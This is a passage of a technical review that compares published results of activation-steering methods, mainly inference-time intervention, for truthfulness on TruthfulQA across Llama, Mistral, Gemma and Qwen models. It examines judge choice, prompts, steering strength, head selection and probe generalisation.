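Zhan and colleagues also measured ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the third such measurement. With gpt-5-mini as the judge, True rose from 33.27% to 54.59%, while MC1 rose from 28.52% to 32.80%. The unsteered model's True score was 67% with the most lenient of the three judges, 49% with GPT-4 and 33% with gpt-5-mini, the strictest. ITI raised the score by more than 20 points with the most lenient and strictest judges, but did not raise it with GPT-4. This suggests that strictness doesn't explain the missing gain, because the gain should then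 have been smallest with gpt-5-mini.

This makes *TruthFlow* the outlier among the three. Each group was promoting its own method, so it might have put little effort into tuning ITI, but it had no reason to exaggerate ITI's success. A large gain for ITI reported by a rival group is therefore somewhat more credible than a failure to find one.

The choice of judge matters even more for True\*Info. Zhan and colleagues defined informativeness strictly, and only 5.27% of the unsteered answers and 6.23% of the steered ones met their definition. True\*Info rose by less than two points, from 1.75% to 3.40%, although this is nearly a doubling, much like Alpaca's in the original paper.

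Wang and colleagues also graded the same answers with BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two texts are. They counted an answer as true if it was closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. With ITI, the number of true answers rose from 195 to 200 under BLEURT but fell from 202 to 197 under GPT-4. Both changes are too small to be meaningful, so it isn't surprising that they go in opposite directions. The choice of grader also affects which method scores higher. TruthX is slightly ahead of TruthFlow under BLEURT, with 239 true answers to 237, but clearly behind it under GPT-4, with 230 to 243.

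### An unsteered score that doesn't fit

Cheng and colleagues also report some puzzling figures. Their Info score for the unsteered model is 99.51%, which means that only about four of its 817 answers were uninformative. But when they tested their own method at strengths of 2 and 5, far below their main setting of 60, Info was 84.35% both times.

Raising the threshold that triggers steering gave the same figure. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 the method should almost never intervene, and the written answers scored 65.04% for True and 84.35% for Info at both settings. These are probably the unsteered model's scores, yet Info is 15 points below the official baseline. The runs seem to cover only half of the benchmark, since the percentages fit whole numbers of answers out of 409. That can't explain the gap, because the official baseline has only four uninformative answers in the whole benchmark,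 and these runs would have 64 in one half.

Some of the other methods in Cheng and colleagues' comparison show the same pattern. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a mean-difference vector to the residual stream, has an Info score of 83.84%, and two methods developed for controlling refusals have scores of 86.17% and 90.09%. Only one method, SADI, comes close to the baseline, at 98.53%. Cheng and colleagues probably generated the baseline answers differently from most of the others, for instance with another prompt or length limit.

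If so, it is fairer to compare ITI with the nearly unsteered runs, and ITI would look better than Cheng and colleagues report. Those runs have a True\*Info of 54.86%, so ITI's 76.11% would be a gain of 21 points instead of 10, and its Info would fall by 4 points instead of 19.

It would also undermine Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that steering comes too late if it starts only after the monitor has detected a problem. They infer this because their method without backtracking scored 62.11% on True\*Info, below the official baseline of 66.50%. Compared with 54.86%, however, late steering still helps, though less than steering with backtracking.

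### Prompts, heads and strength

MC1 involves no judge and no randomness, so the unsteered model should get the same score from everyone who asks it the same questions in the same way. It doesn't. The baseline of Cheng and colleagues corresponds to 273 of 817 questions, and that of Zhan and colleagues to 233. The difference of 40 questions is as large as the whole MC1 gain from ITI in the paper by Cheng and colleagues. (The baseline in *TruthFlow* differs from theirs by only 1.4 points, which the choice of 409 questions could easily explain.)

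The most obvious possible explanation is the difference in prompts. Li and colleagues preceded each TruthfulQA question with six trivia questions and answers, and an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. One of the six examples gives this reply to a question about the square root of a banana. Wang and colleagues told the model to be "a helpful, honest and concise assistant" and to answer concisely. They used this prompt for both written answers and multiple choice. Cheng and colleagues don't describe their prompt.

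The prompt could change both the baseline and the effect of ITI. A model needs less steering to write "I have no comment" when its prompt contains an example of that answer. A mismatch between fitting and use could also matter. Li and colleagues fit their vectors on bare question-answer pairs and add the trivia examples and the instruction only when the model answers. This evidently did no harm on LLaMA-7B. If Wang and colleagues fitted ITI in the same way, they applied vectors from plain text to a chat model with a system message in its prompt.

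Other methods also scored lower in Wang and colleagues' tests than in Zhan and colleagues' results. DoLa, which contrasts layers, scored 24.94% on MC1 in Wang and colleagues' test, 7 points below the unsteered model. Zhan and colleagues list 33.70% for DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Activation decoding, which also changes the model's output probabilities, has 30.32% in the first paper and 33.00% in the second. Neither method uses truth vectors, so a badly fitted vector can't explain their lower scores. Something that all the methods share, such as the prompt, is a more likely cause.

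Steering strength is the other main possible explanation, because changing it can turn ITI's effect on this model from a gain into a loss. In the strength tests by Zhan and colleagues, which used 48 heads, ITI still raised MC1 at a strength of 15 (to 32.08%) but lowered it at 20, and at 30 MC1 was 6.6 points below the unsteered model's. The number of heads also affects MC1. In a separate test, it was 27.25% with one or two heads (slightly below the unsteered model's), 31.44% with ten and 17.82% with all 1,024.

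Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues state how many heads ITI steered or how strongly, but the Info scores are a clue. In the original experiments, stronger steering produced more non-answers. In *TruthFlow*, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave only three fewer informative answers out of 409 with ITI, which suggests that the steering was too weak to do much. But the same group's ITI made many of Llama-3's trivia answers uninformative, so the steering would have to be weak only on Llama-2. Non-Linear ITI, a variant that chooses its heads with a small neural network, also reduced the number of truthful answers by 27 in their test of Llama-2, which is too many for a very weak intervention. Badly chosen heads would be consistent with both Llama-2 results.

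In the paper by Cheng and colleagues, plain ITI increased True more than in either of the other two papers, even though it probably steered along the probes' weights, the direction that had worked less well on LLaMA-7B. A different steering strength could explain the larger gain. Cheng and colleagues searched strengths from 40 to 80 for their own method. If they did the same for ITI, they gave it a better chance than it would have had with the settings for LLaMA-7B.

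Different random seeds could explain part of the disagreement about written answers, but hardly the 6-point disagreement about MC1. Li and colleagues ran ITI on LLaMA-7B with five random seeds and report a standard deviation of 0.0495 for True\*Info. They don't give a unit, but it must be a fraction, meaning 5 percentage points, because if they were using percentages, the multiple-choice figure (0.00435) would amount to far less than one question. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same code would typically differ by several points, and occasionally by more than ten, though Li and colleagues call the results "quite stable". For multiple choice the standard deviation is only 0.4 points.

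None of the three reruns of ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered model, which would have made them easier to compare. It measures how much the intervention changed the model's output distribution, whatever the units of α, and Li and colleagues report it for most of their ITI runs on TruthfulQA.

### Multiple choice against written answers

Even within one paper, the two formats often give conflicting results for the same intervention. The original comparison on LLaMA-7B, which limited each method to 5% of the questions, has several examples.

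| LLaMA-7B | True\*Info (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples in the prompt, with ITI | 51.4 | 32.5 |

ITI improved the written answers by 13 points and left the multiple-choice score unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on the same questions improved one score and lowered the other. Putting TruthfulQA questions and answers in the prompt did better than ITI in both formats, and adding ITI to that prompt again improved only the written answers.

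The multiple-choice score did rise, to 28.8%, when Li and colleagues fitted ITI on half of the questions instead of 5%, while True\*Info stayed at about the same level (42.3%). The extra data may have improved the vectors in a way that affects only how the model ranks answers, or the higher strength in that experiment may have raised the score. Researchers who fitted ITI on 5% of the questions and measured only multiple choice would have concluded that it doesn't work.

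The opposite mistake is also possible and would be worse. Cheng and colleagues tested their own method on Llama-2-7B-Chat at strengths from 2 to 500.

| Score (%) | α = 2 | α = 25 | α = 60 | α = 70 | α = 100 | α = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 36.43 | 43.33 | 48.71 | 52.51 | 55.75 | 43.03 |
| MC2 | 52.96 | 62.02 | 66.58 | 70.89 | 74.35 | 75.48 |
| True | 67.24 | 80.18 | 93.88 | 93.26 | 97.83 | 89.99 |
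| Info | 84.35 | 91.06 | 85.81 | 76.38 | 18.51 | 6.36 |
| True\*Info | 56.72 | 73.01 | 80.56 | 71.24 | 18.11 | 5.68 |

MC1 is highest at a steering strength of 100, where more than four fifths of the written answers are uninformative, and MC2 is highest at 500, where almost all of them are. Choosing the strength by multiple-choice scores alone would therefore produce a model that is of little use in conversation.

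MC1 and MC2 may have risen partly because the monitor treats true and false candidates differently. But a multiple-choice test can't detect non-answers under any method, because the model doesn't write its own answers.

Which version of a method scores better can also depend on the format. Cheng and colleagues tried a variant that applies the same strength whenever it steers, instead of adjusting the strength to the estimated risk of error. The variant's True\*Info was higher than that of the full method (82.08% against 80.56%), but its MC1 was almost 6 points lower (42.96% against 48.71%). They cite the comparison as evidence that adjusting the strength works, but only the multiple-choice result supports this.

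### TruthX on two models with one name

The discrepancy is larger for TruthX, which edits activations with an autoencoder. Hu and colleagues list its MC1 as 50.67% under the heading "LLaMA2-7B", while *TruthFlow* lists it as 31.54% under "Llama2-7B".

The two papers tested different models. Hu and colleagues used the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat training and scores 24.60% without steering. Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they abbreviate to "Llama2-7B" and which scores 32.03%. TruthX raised the base model's score by 26 points and lowered the chat model's by half a point, or two questions. TruthX needs a separately trained autoencoder for each model, so success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other.

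TruthX had such a large effect on the base model that it would still be surprising if it did nothing for the chat version. In the same test by Wang and colleagues, it improved the answers the chat model wrote, but not its ranking of prepared ones. The number of truthful written answers rose from 202 to 230 according to GPT-4, and from 195 to 239 according to BLEURT.

A wrong strength setting would produce this pattern. Hu and colleagues used TruthX's official code and trained weights, with the strength of 4.5 that its developers recommend for multiple choice. Wang and colleagues give no strength for TruthX. If they left it at 1.0, the setting for written answers, they tested TruthX fairly on written answers but at too low a strength on multiple choice. Hu and colleagues also used the six trivia examples as a prompt, while Wang and colleagues used their chat prompt. Running TruthX on the chat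 model at both strengths, with each prompt, would show whether the strength or the prompt matters.

Someone who splits TruthfulQA differently from TruthX's developers may test on questions that the developers used to train the published weights. That overlap would make the score too high, so it can't be why Wang and colleagues found such a low one.

### Copied scores and the released model

Zhan and colleagues report the same low scores for TruthX, an MC1 of 31.54% and an MC2 of 48.65%. Their scores for TruthFlow on this model also match the earlier paper's to the second decimal. They almost certainly copied both rows from that paper, so the matching TruthX results come from a single experiment and don't confirm each other.

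Copying scores from other papers also mixes baselines. Zhan and colleagues list TruthX's copied score of 31.54% in the same table as their own unsteered score of 28.52%, so TruthX appears to gain 3 points. In the paper it comes from, that score is a small loss from the baseline. Likewise, TruthFlow's copied MC1 of 34.47% appears to be a gain of 6 points instead of 2.4.

Researchers testing ITI can avoid most of these problems by using the edited copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Li and colleagues published along with their code. This copy includes the original group's choice of heads, directions and strength. Hu and colleagues probably used it for the ITI row in their table. The MC1 in that row, 34.64%, lies between the steered scores of Zhan and colleagues (32.80%) and Cheng and colleagues (38.31%). But Hu and colleagues list no score for the unsteered chat model, so the gain is unknown.

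The released model would also allow a direct test of the judges. It and the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat would answer all 817 questions with the same prompt, and the Llama-2 judges, GPT-4 and a few people would grade the 1,634 answers. If the Llama-2 judges' grades showed a large improvement and GPT-4's showed none, the human labels would show which were right. If all three sets of grades showed an improvement, the prompt or the ITI setup in *TruthFlow* would have to explain why the gain is missing there. The released model's vectors come from TruthfulQA, so the size of the gain would be inflated if the fitting used the test questions, but the comparison could still settle the dispute about judges.

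## Results on Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and other models

Groups that tested ITI on Llama-2-7B-Chat disagree about whether it helps, so a result from any single model is weak evidence about the method in general, and tests on other models are useful. Because activation spaces differ between models, researchers nearly always refit ITI for each new model, and they score it on TruthfulQA itself. Their results therefore show how often the method works on a new model, but not whether any one vector transfers.

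### Alpaca and Vicuna

In the original paper by Li and colleagues, LLaMA-7B's two instruction-trained relatives, Alpaca and Vicuna, responded more strongly to ITI than LLaMA-7B did.

| Model | True\*Info (%), unsteered → ITI | Multiple choice (%), unsteered → ITI | Cross-entropy, unsteered → ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
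| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. A cross-entropy of *c* nats means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>. ITI lowered this probability from 11.5% to 9.0% for LLaMA-7B, from 7.7% to 5.4% for Alpaca and from 7.2% to 3.5% for Vicuna. Li and colleagues call the increase in cross-entropy relatively low, which is generous for Vicuna because its probability halved.

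### Six chat models in one comparison

*TruthFlow* reports ITI scores for six models, the widest set from a single group. The models are Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model answered 409 test questions, and GPT-4 judged the written answers.

| Model | True\*Info, unsteered (%) | True\*Info, ITI (%) | MC1, unsteered (%) | MC1, ITI (%) |
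|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.56 | 43.11 | 32.03 | 30.81 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.79 | 47.43 | 28.12 | 27.14 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.97 | 49.32 | 32.76 | 35.45 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 74.39 | 71.07 | 47.43 | 46.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 69.99 | 64.34 | 47.43 | 43.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.33 | 61.46 | 35.21 | 36.43 |

ITI raised both True and MC1 scores on Llama-3 and Gemma and lowered both on the other four models. The changes were small. The largest change in True was on Llama-2-13B, where truthful answers fell from 230 to 211, a difference of 1.3 unpaired standard errors. ITI had no clear effect on average across the six models. Truthful answers fell from 1,509 to 1,474 and correct MC1 choices from 912 to 900, each out of 2,454.

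MC1 on Mistral v0.3 might be an exception. If steering changed the outcome on a tenth of the questions, the loss of 16 correct choices would be 2.5 paired standard errors. But one result of that size is weaker evidence among twelve comparisons than it would be alone. True\*Info and MC1 also moved in the same direction on all six models. If the two were unrelated, this would happen about once in 64 times, so at least some of the small changes are probably real.

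The training data may have put ITI at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues kept only the best answer and the first incorrect answer to each training question. If they fitted ITI on the same data, it had 816 labelled answers, compared with almost 3,000 in half of TruthfulQA. This probably didn't matter much, since Li and colleagues found that ITI's scores level off early as the training set grows.

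The choice of heads seems to matter more. Gemma gave 236 truthful answers with Non-Linear ITI, a variant that chooses heads differently, compared with 272 with ITI and 263 without steering. Llama-2-13B gave more truthful answers with Non-Linear ITI (235) than with ITI (211). On both models, the two versions of ITI differed more from each other than ITI did from no steering.

*TruthFlow*'s own method, which predicts a separate correction for each question, raised the TruthfulQA True\*Info score of all six models, by between 1.3 points (Llama-2-13B) and 15.0 points (Gemma). Mistral and Llama-2 can therefore be steered, so the losses under ITI come from ITI or its settings.

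### Choosing other heads in Llama and Qwen

Zhan and colleagues studied how to choose which attention heads to steer. They suspected that a linear probe misses heads whose outputs distinguish true from false answers nonlinearly.

REAL trains a small autoencoder for each attention head, which compresses the head's output into a sequence of eight codes, each from a list of 32. Two more networks learn which sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The ratio of the two networks' probabilities for a new answer is its truth rating. The head's score is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. REAL picks the 48 heads with the highest scores and steers them along ITI's usual mean-difference directions, slightly more strongly for heads with higher scores. On Llama-2-7B-Chat at a strength of 15, varying the strength by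 score added less than a point to MC1, so most of REAL's advantage there came from its choice of heads.

The table lists MC1 for seven models, in order of their unsteered scores.

| Model | Unsteered (%) | ITI (%) | ITI with REAL's heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
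| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

ITI helped the three weakest models but made the two Qwen models much worse. With ITI, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did hardly better on TruthfulQA than random guessing. Guessing would pick the best answer a little more than one time in five, since the questions have an average of 4.1 false answers each.

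Its written answers got worse too. With gpt-5-mini as the judge, the share of truthful answers fell from 76.1% to 57.5%, while the share of informative ones rose slightly, from 22.7% to 25.8%. More frequent refusals would have raised the truthful share and lowered the informative one. With REAL's heads, 80.6% of the answers were truthful and 39.8% were informative. The two methods' lists of 48 heads barely overlap in this model.

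Zhan and colleagues report that REAL improves on ITI by 81.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but ITI scored almost 16 points below the unsteered model. REAL's improvement over the unsteered model is 4.2 points, or 10.5%.

They suspect that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama 3.1 because these models use grouped-query attention, in which heads share part of their computation. All three models in the table that use it lost accuracy under ITI, while three of the four that don't use it gained. But the results in *TruthFlow* don't fit this explanation. ITI raised scores there only on Llama-3 and Gemma 2, which also use grouped-query attention, and lowered them on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which don't. REAL, which also steers individual heads, improves Qwen's results, so shared computation doesn't make such gains impossible.

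ITI may have been too strong for Qwen, since setting the strength too high also turned its gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat into a loss. Testing a range of strengths on Qwen would show whether a lower one works.

### A conflicting result for Qwen2.5-7B

Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, one of six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They report that their backtracking method beat both ITI and the unsteered model on all six. They show the scores in a chart, but they state in the text that backtracking scored 24.61 points higher on MC1 than the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B and 23.50 points higher than ITI, which implies that ITI gained about 1.1 points over the unsteered model. The same calculation for MC2 gives ITI a gain of 0.2 points.

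Zhan and colleagues found that ITI lowered the same model's scores by 8.8 points on MC1 and 12.4 on MC2. The two MC1 results are almost ten points apart, and neither score involves a judge. The groups probably ran different versions of ITI. Cheng and colleagues seem to have steered 24 heads along the probes' weights, while Zhan and colleagues steered along mean differences, probably in 48 heads. The 24-head version may have changed the model much less, which would explain why its effects were so small in either direction.

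The backtracking method raised MC1 from 50.00% to 69.00% on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the largest model in any of these papers. Cheng and colleagues list no ITI score for this model. They probably used a sample of the questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 409 or 817 gives 69.00%. If the sample was 100 questions, the gain is 2.8 unpaired standard errors. As in the other multiple-choice tests, the method's monitor may have inflated the score, and they don't report results for written answers on the Qwen models.

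### Do gains shrink as the unsteered score rises?

A model that already avoids most myths has fewer answers to correct, so steering should help it less. This could explain why ITI did so well on LLaMA-7B and its relatives in 2023 and so poorly on later models. Comparisons within one paper are the best test of this, because unsteered scores differ so much between papers. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat has an unsteered MC1 of 28.12% in *TruthFlow* and 35.38% in Zhan and colleagues' results.

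In Zhan and colleagues' table, unsteered MC1 correlates strongly with the change under ITI, at −0.83, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. In *TruthFlow*, the correlation is −0.50 for MC1 and −0.41 for True\*Info. With only six models, a correlation would need to be stronger than about −0.81 to be distinguishable from chance.

There are also clear counterexamples:

- Vicuna started 21 points above LLaMA-7B on True\*Info and gained almost twice as much from ITI.
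- Gemma had a higher unsteered True\*Info than Llama-2-13B, but ITI raised Gemma's score and lowered Llama's.
- Gemma also had the largest gain of all six models from *TruthFlow*'s own method, although it had the third-highest unsteered score.
- The backtracking method gained 15.3 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 33.41%, and 19 points on the Qwen model that started at 50%.

A lack of room for improvement also can't explain why scores fall. It predicts gains that approach zero, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had 60% of the MC1 questions wrong when ITI took away 16 points. Damage from the steering itself is a better explanation for such losses. Suppose steering turns a share *s* of the model's choices into random guesses. If the model was right with probability *p* and a guess is right with probability *g*, its score changes by

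$$\Delta = -s\,(p-g)$$

With *s* at 30% and *g* at 22%, a model that starts at 25.5% accuracy loses one point. The same disruption lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 40.2% by 5.5 points, because that model has more correct choices to lose. Any answers that steering corrects would offset this loss, and for LLaMA-7B a few corrections are enough to produce a net gain.

REAL's results are consistent with both effects. With its choice of heads, steering raised scores by an average of 9.9 points on the three models with the lowest unsteered scores and 4.3 points on the other four, and no model's score fell. ITI's change from a gain on Llama-2-7B to a large loss on Qwen must therefore have a second cause, such as badly chosen heads or steering that was too strong.

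The unsteered score is also hard to separate from other differences between the models. In Zhan and colleagues' table, the three models with the highest unsteered scores are also the newest and the only ones with grouped-query attention.

### A random-projection method tested on about forty questions

Truth vectors are usually computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that averages miss part of the signal. For example, if the activations along some direction are −1 and +1 for two false answers and −3 and +3 for two true answers, both pairs average zero. A mean-difference vector is therefore zero along that direction, even though the true answers are more spread out.

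Their method, HiDRA, makes such differences visible to an average. It multiplies the activations *x* by a large random matrix *A*, which produces a longer list of numbers. It then applies a function σ called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant, 0.7 in the TruthfulQA tests. In the example, the false answers now average 0.15 and the true ones 0.45, so there is a difference to steer along. HiDRA adds the mean-difference vector *d* in this larger space and then reverses both steps:

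$$x_{\text{new}} = A^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d\big)$$

Here *A*<sup>†</sup> is the pseudo-inverse of *A*, which maps the longer list back to the original space.

Pham and colleagues tested HiDRA on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, both without chat training. They compared it with Mean-AcT, an existing method based on mean shifts, but not with ITI. The table shows the results with steering at every token. Its Info scores are True\*Info divided by True.

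| Model | Steering | True (%) | Info (%) | True\*Info (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 70.0 | 55.0 | 38.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 62.5 | 65.0 | 40.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HiDRA | 62.5 | 67.5 | 42.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 45.0 | 77.5 | 34.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 55.0 | 67.5 | 37.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | HiDRA | 57.5 | 67.9 | 39.06 |

True\*Info rose on both models. Llama's answers became more truthful but less informative. Gemma's became more informative, but the share that were truthful fell, even though the method is meant to induce truthfulness.

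Pham and colleagues split only 81 TruthfulQA questions between fitting the vectors and testing them. The True and Info scores for the unsteered models and Mean-AcT are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test set probably had 40 questions. If so, Gemma's True score fell from 28 answers to 25, and Llama's rose from 18 to about 23. The unpaired standard error of such a difference is about 11 points, so all of these changes could be due to chance.

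Pham and colleagues report standard deviations of only about one point for HiDRA's True\*Info, but these come from repeated runs and don't include the variation from which questions they sampled. They also tried eleven strengths and reported the best one for each method. HiDRA had a further advantage because they tried two sizes of random matrix for it. A test on all 817 questions, with the strength fixed beforehand, would show whether HiDRA improves on an ordinary mean difference.

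### The survey of 36 models

*Steering Off Course* (2025), the broadest survey of steering across models, covers up to 36 models from 14 families but doesn't test ITI. It tests DoLa, the layer-contrasting method, as well as function vectors and task vectors, which extract a task such as translation from worked examples and insert it into the model's activations. It found that results varied widely between models and that many models didn't improve.

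Function vectors and task vectors are meant to make a model perform a task, so their failures are only indirect evidence about truth vectors. DoLa is more relevant because it is designed to improve factual accuracy, but it doesn't use a truth vector. The survey is therefore a reason to distrust steering results based on a few models, but it doesn't measure how often ITI fails.

DoLa's scores in *TruthFlow* varied by model and answer format, so testing a single model or format can mislead. DoLa lowered MC1 on all six models, by 2.2 points (Llama-2-13B) to 11.2 points (Mistral v0.2). In written answers, it raised the True score on four of the six, by up to 3.2 points. Llama-3 was one of those four, but it lost 7.6 points on MC1.

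### Related models and frontier models

None of the comparisons above copies a truth vector from one model to another. This would be possible between models with the same architecture, such as LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, or Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version. The second model in each pair was trained starting from the first one's weights, so a direction that is useful in the first might still work in the second.

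Related models responded alike when researchers refitted ITI on each. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, MC1 rose on both the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and fell on both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In *TruthFlow*, both versions of Mistral lost accuracy. This could be because related models share the same useful heads, or because the same settings were wrong for both.

A direct test would be to steer Alpaca with LLaMA-7B's heads and vectors. Alpaca's own vectors doubled its True\*Info, a large enough gain to measure how much of it remains with LLaMA-7B's. It would also help to compare the two models' vectors for the same head by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Li and colleagues used this measure to compare vectors from small and large training sets within LLaMA-7B.

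None of these papers tests a current frontier model. ITI requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run it only on models whose weights are public. Developers can steer their own models. Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on steering Gemini with TruthfulQA, but Google has since released newer generations of Gemini. The largest model with an ITI score in *TruthFlow* or Zhan and colleagues' paper is Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 2023, and ITI lowered its MC1 score in both papers.

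## Why a vector fitted on misconceptions may not help with other questions

Vectors fitted on TruthfulQA raised multiple-choice trivia scores on two older Llama models, but they lowered the accuracy of Llama-3's written answers to the same kind of question. The answer format, the steering strength and the choice of attention heads may all have contributed to this difference. Or the vectors may represent something other than truth.

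### Two explanations

The optimistic explanation is that a language model represents whether a statement is true in much the same way for every subject, and that the vector points along this representation. Such a representation would help the model predict text, since an accurate encyclopedia article tends to stay accurate whatever its subject. Fitting averages over all 38 of TruthfulQA's categories, so anything specific to law or health should largely cancel out, leaving what true answers have in common. The vector would then be expected to help wherever the model has the right information, and the multiple-choice gains on trivia are consistent with that.

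The pessimistic explanation also depends on the averaging step, which keeps everything the true answers share, whether or not it has to do with truth. Lin and colleagues built the questions around misconceptions, so true answers often deny a myth, and can do so in all 38 categories. They may also hedge more or claim less. A vector that captured only these habits would still raise scores on new TruthfulQA questions, even in categories missing from the fitting data. But a trivia question usually has no myth to deny. If someone asks who wrote a novel, a push towards denial or hedging makes the model less likely to give a name, and Llama-3's trivia answers did become less informative under ITI.

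The choice of fitting data determines whether truth and denial get mixed up. Suppose that a model's activations had only two coordinates, one for truth and one for denial:

| Statement | Truth | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins can't fly | 1 | 1 |
| Penguins can fly | 0 | 0 |
| Bats can fly | 1 | 0 |
| Bats can't fly | 0 | 1 |

With only the penguin statements, the mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 1), an equal mixture of truth and denial. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would give the same mixture. With all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0.5) and the false ones average (0, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), which has no denial component.

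### A toy example of a mixed vector

A real vector could well contain both truth and myth-denial. In this invented example, a vector of length one has 0.6 units of truth and 0.8 units of myth-denial. The weights measure how much one unit of each improves the answers on a given dataset.

| Dataset | Weights (truth, denial) | Effect of truth part | Effect of denial part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
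| TruthfulQA | 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Trivia | 1, −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The same vector helps seven times as much on TruthfulQA as on trivia. Steering twice as hard doubles both gains, so the ratio stays the same. If denial did slightly more harm on another dataset than it does on trivia, with a weight of −0.75, the vector would not change the score, and at −1 it would lower the score.

A vector of pure truth would score 1.0 on both datasets. It would do five times better on trivia but worse on TruthfulQA, so a researcher choosing the vector with the highest TruthfulQA score would reject it.

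The weights can also depend on the answer format, since steering that helps a model rank two answers can make it refuse when it has to write its own. If the denial weight for multiple-choice trivia were 0.25, its total would be 0.8. The example assumes that the effects add up, which is unlikely in real models under strong steering.

### Probes trained on TruthfulQA

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a general signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat by training probes on one dataset and testing whether they could tell true from false on another. They trained two linear probes on the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token. One used logistic regression, and the other used the difference between the mean activations of true and false answers, the same calculation used to get ITI's vectors.

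On new TruthfulQA questions, the logistic regression probe was right 82.3% of the time and the mean-difference probe 77.1%. Liu and colleagues then applied both to eight other datasets, where guessing scores 50%. They also trained two new probes on 41 datasets that did not include these eight. The table gives the accuracy of all four probes in percent.

| Test dataset | Trained on TruthfulQA, logistic regression | Trained on TruthfulQA, mean difference | Trained on 41 datasets, logistic regression | Trained on 41 datasets, mean difference |
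|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.40 | 51.70 | 63.90 | 58.52 |
| TriviaQA | 54.70 | 50.42 | 71.36 | 71.88 |
| SciQ | 51.25 | 49.80 | 76.90 | 82.60 |
| XSum | 58.06 | 53.06 | 63.98 | 75.82 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 52.30 | 49.56 | 80.66 | 71.38 |
| StoryCloze | 62.26 | 50.19 | 70.71 | 73.06 |
| HellaSwag | 50.02 | 50.98 | 64.40 | 59.50 |
| CoPA | 46.50 | 50.00 | 62.00 | 71.00 |
| Average | 54.44 | 50.71 | 69.24 | 70.47 |

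The TruthfulQA probes did little better than guessing. Some of these datasets are questionable tests of truth, since StoryCloze, HellaSwag and CoPA ask for the most plausible continuation or cause, and XSum and CNN/Daily Mail ask whether a summary fits a news article. But the probes did no better on the three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ, which has science exam questions), where they averaged 55.5% and 50.6%.

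The model evidently had information about the SciQ answers that the TruthfulQA probes missed. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether each answer was correct, it was right on 82.3% of the SciQ answers and 63.3% across all eight datasets.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model on TruthfulQA to judge answers, a far more flexible method than a linear probe. The fine-tuned model scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA but averaged 56.5% on other datasets, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the training data and not in the restriction to a single direction. However, it averaged 64.6% on the three factual datasets, well above the probes. The model therefore seems to learn something from TruthfulQA that carries over to ordinary factual questions, even if a linear probe doesn't capture it.

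The mean-difference result may also understate how well the direction separates true answers from false ones. Liu and colleagues' probe labels an answer true if its score along the direction is at least zero. If every true answer in a new dataset scored 5.2 and every false one 5.0, the probe would label them all true and get 50%, even though the direction ranks every pair correctly. The probe's accuracy is close to 50% on seven of the eight datasets, as one would expect if it gave nearly every answer the same label. Steering doesn't use the threshold, so a direction could fail this test and still point from false answers toward true ones. Measuring how often a true answer scores higher than a false one would show whether this direction does.

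### Probes trained on many datasets

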